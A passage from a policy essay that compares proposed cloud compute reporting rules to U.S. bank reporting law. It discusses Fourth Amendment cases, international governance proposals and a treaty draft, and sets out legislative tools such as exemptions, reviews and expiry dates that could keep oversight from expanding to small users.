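If the rule set a fixed compute threshold, the provider would have little to judge and few customers to report. Even in Kumar and Manning's high forecast, only 306 released models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas American institutions file 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year. Developers also train models that they never release, but almost certainly not thousands of times as many.

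The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal would have required more judgement, because reporting depended on whether a customer's model could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu (2025) notes in the law journal article *Compute Monitoring* that such activity included generating misinformation and tricking people into giving up information. Almost any large language model can write a convincing false message, so a cautious provider might have reported every foreign customer training such a model, unless the department had defined the dangerous models narrowly.

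However, Lu reads the proposal as requiring providers to report only training they know about, not to search for it. Federal law similarly requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to look for them. A bank, by contrast, must also report what it has reason to suspect, so it can be penalized for missing something. A provider that is responsible only for what it knows may prefer to know less about its customers' work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell confidential computing, which processes a customer's data in a sealed part of the hardware that the provider cannot read.

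For a small customer, the more likely problem is losing access to compute, just as remittance firms have lost bank accounts. If a provider earns $10 from renting a chip to a foreign student for a weekend, but verifying her identity costs $15 (both figures are invented), it has a reason to turn her away.

### Can officials get the records without a warrant?

Since *Miller*, people have had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records, on the theory that they gave the bank the information voluntarily. If the same theory covers cloud providers, a student has no Fourth Amendment interest in her provider's records of the computing power she rents.

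The Supreme Court limited the theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone companies' records of the cell sites a customer's phone had used. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain these records, so they generally need a warrant. It distinguished the records from bank records because they reveal far more about a person's life, and because people do not really choose to share them, since it is hard to take part in modern society without a phone. The second reason could also apply to bank accounts, but the Court left the rule on bank records in place.

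The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia had obtained data from Google about phones near the building. A six-to-three majority held that this was a search, even though the data covered only a short period. The Court compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* points out.

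In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) take two questions from the decision: how sensitive the information is, and whether the customer shared it because she wanted the company to see or use it.

Suppose the student is training a small model on her family's medical records. The provider needs her name, card number and hours of use to bill her. This information reveals little and she supplies it for the provider's own use, so a court would probably treat it like bank records. The medical records are sensitive and she uploads them only for the machine to process, so they are more like her emails.

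Lu had reached much the same conclusion before *Chatrie*. She expects the Fourth Amendment to protect encrypted content but not records of how much compute someone bought or used. Courts had not settled the question for cloud computing and disagreed about whether customers give up protection by accepting a provider's terms of service. Lu adds that a provider forced to inspect its customers' files might count as the government's agent, in which case the Fourth Amendment would apply to its searches.

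*Carpenter* would therefore do little to stop a government from demanding the name and chip-hours of every customer, however small. It would be more of an obstacle to a rule that made providers find out what those customers were computing, but a regulator interested in small users would need that information. A 10^26 FLOP run warrants attention because of its size, whereas a student's weekend of computing on one chip looks much the same whether she is modelling her family's illnesses or a pathogen.

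### A FATF for AI

Governments have not created an equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for AI, but several people have proposed one. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) modelled their plan partly on FATF and partly on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify that each country's rules for civilian AI met common standards. Other governments could refuse to export specialised hardware to a country without a certificate, and might have to refuse in order to keep their own certificates.

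Restricting chip exports could put more pressure on a government than FATF's grey list does. FATF relies on many separate banks being cautious, whereas only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the governments that control exports of those chips could cut a country off directly.

SCSP, an American technology policy group, has suggested a body in which members review each other's regulators and those that break the rules face consequences in the market. Governments would hold two-thirds of the votes and other members one-third. If those other members included AI companies, the companies could vote against extending the rules to small actors when they considered it too expensive, whereas banks have no vote at FATF. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends learning from FATF's history for the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries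 discuss common rules for AI.

Even if such a body focused on large developers, the way it graded countries could still lead to pressure on small users. A country with no large developer would have only resellers, universities and people with a few chips to supervise. If its government feared losing access to hardware, it might register them to show assessors it was acting, much as governments have a reason to do more than FATF asks. A standard that clearly specified which users governments should leave alone would remove much of this pressure.

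### After a disaster

An AI disaster could change compute rules as suddenly as the September 11 attacks changed the rules for banks. The cause of the disaster would probably determine whom the new rules covered.

If a large developer lost control of its own model, that developer and its competitors would be the obvious targets for lawmakers, and a person with one chip would have little to do with the problem. Lawmakers could also build on existing laws in California and the EU that require developers to report serious incidents.

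The result could be different if someone ran a downloaded model on rented chips to design a pathogen. Stricter training rules would not have stopped that person, who didn't train the model. Lawmakers could restrict the release of such models, but copies would already be circulating. They might then require identity checks for all chip rentals. Providers could introduce these checks quickly, and Commerce has already drafted much of the text. Unfinished rules can be revived after a shock, as much of the 1999 know-your-customer proposal was.

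Such checks might be hard to remove once in place. The American compute rules cancelled so far were too new for many officials to depend on them, but investigators who had used compute rental records in fraud, immigration or tax cases for a decade would probably defend them as they now defend cash reports.

### Where a strict aim leads

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a new technology let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction cheaply. Because punishment after the event would come too late, he concluded that a civilisation in that position might survive only with much stronger global governance and extremely effective policing, which could mean watching everyone. He did not claim that such a technology exists. But by his reasoning, a government that believed a dangerous AI model could be trained or run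 on a few chips would have a motive to monitor individuals, even if nobody had evaded an earlier rule.

The most detailed example for compute comes from MIRI, which fears that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it now.

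The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who wanted to use more than 10^22 FLOP would have to submit all of their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. At the rent assumed earlier,

$139 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ $14,000

would pay for 10^22 FLOP. A graduate student with a modest grant could therefore need permission from two governments to train a model. The fine-tuning of Covenant-72B would have fallen just below the line.

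The treaty would also require owners to keep any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold by calculating what an unmonitored owner could do. Sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed in a low-precision format, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also expect that data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 might be hard to find.

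The draft also guards against structuring. Owners could not divide a large group of chips to get below the limit, or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, in case someone assembled a large group from small purchases. Someone who bought two H100s could therefore attract attention. The authors considered registering every such chip and sale but left this out, partly because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have located the large groups.

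They admit that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. FinCEN's border orders also expire, but FinCEN can renew them by itself.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people could train, the 16-chip limit would have to fall at the same rate, reaching a single chip after

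log(16) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.5 years

Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor them all and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead ban research that makes general AI models more capable, so the limit could stay where it was.

This would protect most people's computers, but under the treaty governments would instead check on the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They could scrutinize a researcher for her knowledge even if she owned no chips.

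Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly close and that a treaty would prevent it. Someone who doubts either would see little benefit in the surveillance.

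### Leaving small users alone, or adapting

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale users from compute rules, so a student's privacy would not depend on how a regulator judged her project. The exclusion would be less helpful once a dangerous capability became cheap, because it would exempt the people who could then afford it.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues address that later stage in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as more developers can build a given model, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability does after it has spread. For example, if AI can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital can repair them and keep backups in case an attack succeeds, without the government needing to know who owns a chip.

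Scher and colleagues answer that defence will sometimes be too slow or too hard. A hospital might eventually fix all its software, but attackers could have capable models first. Biological weapons may be cheaper to use than to defend against. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which dangers defence can handle. Where defence works, a government can let a capability spread and has little reason to monitor small users. For a danger like an engineered pathogen, a government might still prefer to control something narrower than chips, such as the supply of laboratory materials.

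### Who has made the banking comparison?

Advocates of more AI oversight, such as Egan and Heim or Trager and colleagues, have done the most to develop the comparison with banking. Journalists and analysts used it mainly to explain the 2024 cloud proposal. Nover traced the idea through the Patriot Act to the Bank Secrecy Act, and Allison and Triolo (2024) also used the banking term in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.

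Few critics seem to have used the history of bank reporting to argue against compute rules. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, came close in a comment on the cloud proposal. Its *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of data collection "akin to bank accounts and financial transactions". The group argued that providers would have to gather personal details from Americans too, because they could not otherwise tell which customers were foreign. It expected hackers to target the records. It also objected to letting providers earn an exemption by voluntarily cooperating with law enforcement, which it said would encourage them to hand over more than the law required.

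The group was probably right that the proposal would have affected Americans. But asking customers whether they are foreign requires much less information than the full identity check for foreigners, and a provider could have chosen to ask Americans for nothing more. The group also objected to the breadth of the proposal as written, including its coverage of free trials and private file storage. It did not argue that a narrow rule on large training runs would later be extended to small users, which is the claim the financial precedent is supposed to support.

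## Which legal limits could keep compute oversight from spreading?

Congress has tried to limit bank reporting in four ways that a legislature could also apply to compute oversight. It restricted access to records, exempted low-risk customers, ordered officials to review the rules, and gave itself a way to end some of them. Reporting still expanded, mostly because each limit had large exceptions or depended on someone acting to reduce a requirement.

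### Restricting access to the records

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, two years after *Miller*. The Act generally requires federal investigators who want a person's bank statements to get that person's consent or use a formal demand such as a subpoena. In most cases they must also notify the person, who can then ask a court to block the demand. The Act does not bind state or local police.

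The Act also does little about the reports that banks send to the government; it mainly protects records that stay at the bank. One exception covers information that another federal law requires a bank to report, so the teacher has no right to notice when her bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) or suspicious activity report (SAR) on her.

For a long time, practical difficulties also limited officials' use of the reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) reports that in 1993 the large number of CTRs made them hard to analyse, and state agencies had only limited access. FinCEN later improved online access, and in 2004 it began giving the FBI copies of essentially all the data. The FBI combined them with other records in a collection of more than 50 data sets, where its staff viewed CTRs about 194,000 times from 2004 to 2006. Over the same years, the number of agencies viewing CTRs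 through FinCEN's online system rose from 109 to 136, and another 110 were waiting for access in October 2007. These changes let officials learn much more about a bank's customers without asking the bank for anything new.

Compute records would be easier to protect if they stayed with the cloud provider, as Egan and Heim proposed for most customers. A law could then require investigators to notify the customer and get a court order. But the Cloud Security Act would allow voluntary reports, which could undermine these protections, as they did in banking.

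A compute law could also limit what officials may use the records for. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) defines its purposes so broadly that the Treasury could direct banks' attention to immigration status in 2026 without a vote in Congress. If a compute law allowed officials to use rental records only to investigate dangerous training runs and chip smuggling, Congress would have to pass a new statute before immigration officials could search them. Such a limit might have prevented the 2026 expansion of the BSA, but it would not have prevented the 2001 expansion, because Congress voted to add terrorism to the act's purposes.

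Someone outside the agencies would have to check that they respected the limit. GAO reports that nine federal agencies had agreements to download BSA data as of March 2023, and FinCEN relies on them to log their own use of it.

### Exempting customers who pose little risk

In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to let banks stop reporting on customers whose cash transactions were of little interest to investigators. The law also set a target for reducing the number of currency transaction reports, and FinCEN described one of its exemption rules as a further step towards that target.

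Banks could exempt other banks, government bodies and companies listed on the main stock exchanges. Smaller businesses had to meet more conditions. In 2008, a restaurant qualified only if it had held its account for at least a year and frequently made cash transactions above $10,000, which usually meant at least eight in 12 months. No more than half its revenue could come from activities FinCEN considered ineligible, such as selling cars or most kinds of gambling. The bank had to file a form, check every year that the restaurant still qualified, and renew the exemption every two years.

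Many banks kept filing reports on customers they could have exempted. They told GAO they were unsure which documents would prove a customer's eligibility and feared criticism from examiners. Officials at two regulators said a customer's own letter about its revenue could be enough, but officials at two others said it would not be.

Suppose the restaurant makes one large deposit a week. At $3.40 per report, GAO's later estimate, the bank spends

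52 × $3.40 ≈ $177 a year

on reporting it. Now suppose the yearly exemption review costs $50, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an examiner's objection will cost the bank $200,000 (these three figures are invented). The exemption then costs the bank $250 a year on average, so it saves $73 by continuing to report a customer it does not suspect of anything. The banks may have exaggerated the danger, since GAO found relatively few violations for the number of examinations. But their fear was enough to keep the reports coming.

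FinCEN changed the exemption rules after GAO's 2008 recommendations, but GAO found much the same problem in 2024. Large and regional banks generally said that exemptions took more time, cost more and carried more risk than filing currency transaction reports (CTRs). Many smaller banks said that few of their business customers qualified. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq listed about 6,000 companies, while the CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023 identified nearly 11 million business customers.

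Officials from the IRS's criminal investigation division, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO they supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants, so investigators were not the main obstacle to such exemptions.

The revenue tests in California and New York avoid the banks' problem, because a developer knows its own revenue and no intermediary takes a risk by exempting it. But if prices rose by 3 percent a year and lawmakers never adjusted the $500 million threshold, its real value would halve in about 23 years. Smaller companies would then fall under the heavier duties, though a student would still be far below the threshold.

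If a rule for cloud providers exempted "low-risk" customers, each provider would have to judge who was low-risk and would expect blame for its mistakes. Lawmakers could instead exempt everyone who rents less than a certain number of chip-hours, which providers already count for billing, and protect providers from penalties for not checking those customers. Without this protection, a cautious provider would probably check them anyway.

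### Ordering officials to review the rules

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to consider whether the currency transaction report (CTR) threshold should change and to report to Congress by January 2022. The Treasury had not issued the report by July 2024. FinCEN officials told GAO that competing priorities, including other tasks from the same Act, had delayed a related review of the reporting requirements.

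In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold. She said senior Treasury officials might raise it, though a related rule proposal had left it unchanged, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (Roland, 2026). In September, French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the threshold report was five years overdue, PYMNTS reported. It was about four years and eight months late, counting from January 2022.

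Missing the deadline did not change the threshold, so banks had to keep filing while inflation made the rule stricter. A duty to review the threshold would put more pressure on officials if the law specified what happened when they failed to finish the review. For example, the threshold could rise with inflation unless the Treasury published reasons against an increase by a set date. H.R. 1799 would make the inflation adjustment automatic.

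In January 2007 the House passed a bill that would have required the Treasury to review the threshold periodically and adjust it for inflation as appropriate. Another bill that year proposed raising it to $30,000, the same figure as in H.R. 1799, although prices have risen considerably since.

A review also needs evidence about whether the rule works. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to currency transaction reports, and that FinCEN's surveys on the usefulness of Bank Secrecy Act reports in general were unreliable. Even a review done on time might therefore have depended heavily on the opinions of banks and investigators.

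The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 FLOP compute threshold, and California's SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions. These provisions help governments keep up with better algorithms and cheaper chips, but they do not prevent oversight from expanding, because the Commission can lower its threshold as well as raise it, and a review in California could lead lawmakers to cover more developers.

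A legislature that wanted to limit expansion could let regulators raise a threshold on their own but require a new vote to lower it. The Treasury has never needed a vote in Congress to change the cash threshold.

### Setting an expiry date

The financial part of the Patriot Act included a section headed "4-year congressional review; expedited consideration", listed in the contents reproduced in *USA Patriot Act*. It let Congress end the Act's financial provisions after four years. Congress did not use this option, and in December 2004 it passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, whose corrections to money-laundering law include a section headed "Repeal of review". That section appears to have removed the option just over three years after Congress created it.

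The clause added little, because Congress can repeal any law it has passed. It mainly offered a faster procedure for doing so. If Congress did not act, the identity checks and other financial duties would continue.

Congress set some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire on December 31, 2005 unless it voted to keep them. That month, some senators blocked the renewal bill with a filibuster, as the Senate Judiciary Committee later recounted. Congress postponed the expiry to March 10, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, and renewed the powers just before that date.

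In 2011 Congress extended three of the powers for another four years. They lapsed on June 1, 2015, when Congress failed to agree in time, and it restored them the next day. But the law that restored them stopped the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, according to *Patriot Act*, an archived encyclopedia article.

Most of the surveillance powers therefore survived their expiry dates, at least for a time. Still, supporters needed a new vote at each date, and in 2015 opponents won a substantial concession. Opponents of the financial duties had no comparable opportunity, because those duties continued without a vote.

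Who can renew a rule matters as much as when it expires. FinCEN's border orders last at most 180 days, but FinCEN can renew them itself and has done so repeatedly. A compute law that expired after five years would restrain the regulator more if only the legislature could extend it.

The law would also need to specify what happens to existing records. If the surveillance powers had expired in 2006, officials could still have used them in foreign intelligence investigations that had already begun. Similarly, agencies could keep searching compute records after the duty to report had ended. FinCEN's planned deletion of American owners' details would be a better model.

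An expiry date also has drawbacks. Developers and cloud providers may delay spending on compliance if they expect the duty to end. The legislature might also let a useful rule lapse because of an unrelated political dispute.

### What if a dangerous capability gets cheaper?

Raising a compute threshold protects small developers from new duties, but it can also give up coverage of dangerous models. Suppose that a model capable of helping someone design a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Assume that the computation it needs falls threefold each year, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, and that the price of computation halves every two years. A government could raise the threshold fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, or lower it to follow the dangerous capability:

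| | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for the capability | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Rent for that computation | $139 million | $7.7 million | $430,000 |
| Threshold that rises with the largest runs | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Threshold that follows the capability | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

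With the rising threshold, after two years a company could train the dangerous model using less than half a percent of the computation that triggers the rule. Even a fixed threshold would be nine times too high to cover the model. With the falling threshold, the rule would still cover the model, but after four years it would also cover university laboratories and small companies that had nothing to do with pathogens.

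A supporter of higher thresholds could reply that the falling threshold only delays the problem, because it would eventually reach individuals too. Other defences would then have to take over as the capability spreads, as Bernardi and colleagues argue. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers and sequences.

This reply works only if the defences are ready in time. In the example, the rent falls below $8 million in two years. If the DNA companies needed five years to introduce screening, a higher threshold would let anyone with $8 million train the model during the roughly three years before screening was in place.

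A legislature could allow each increase in the threshold only after officials found the defences adequate. But the Treasury's overdue report is a reason to doubt that officials would do so promptly, and small developers would remain under the rule in the meantime. If the threshold rose automatically instead, a late assessment could leave a dangerous capability with neither oversight nor a working defence.

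Whether a compute threshold should rise by default depends on the danger. Lawmakers could let the general threshold rise automatically but keep a lower one for biological models, like the one in President Biden's order, because a mistake about an engineered pathogen could kill many people before anyone noticed it. They could also require a new vote before the lower threshold is applied to other models.
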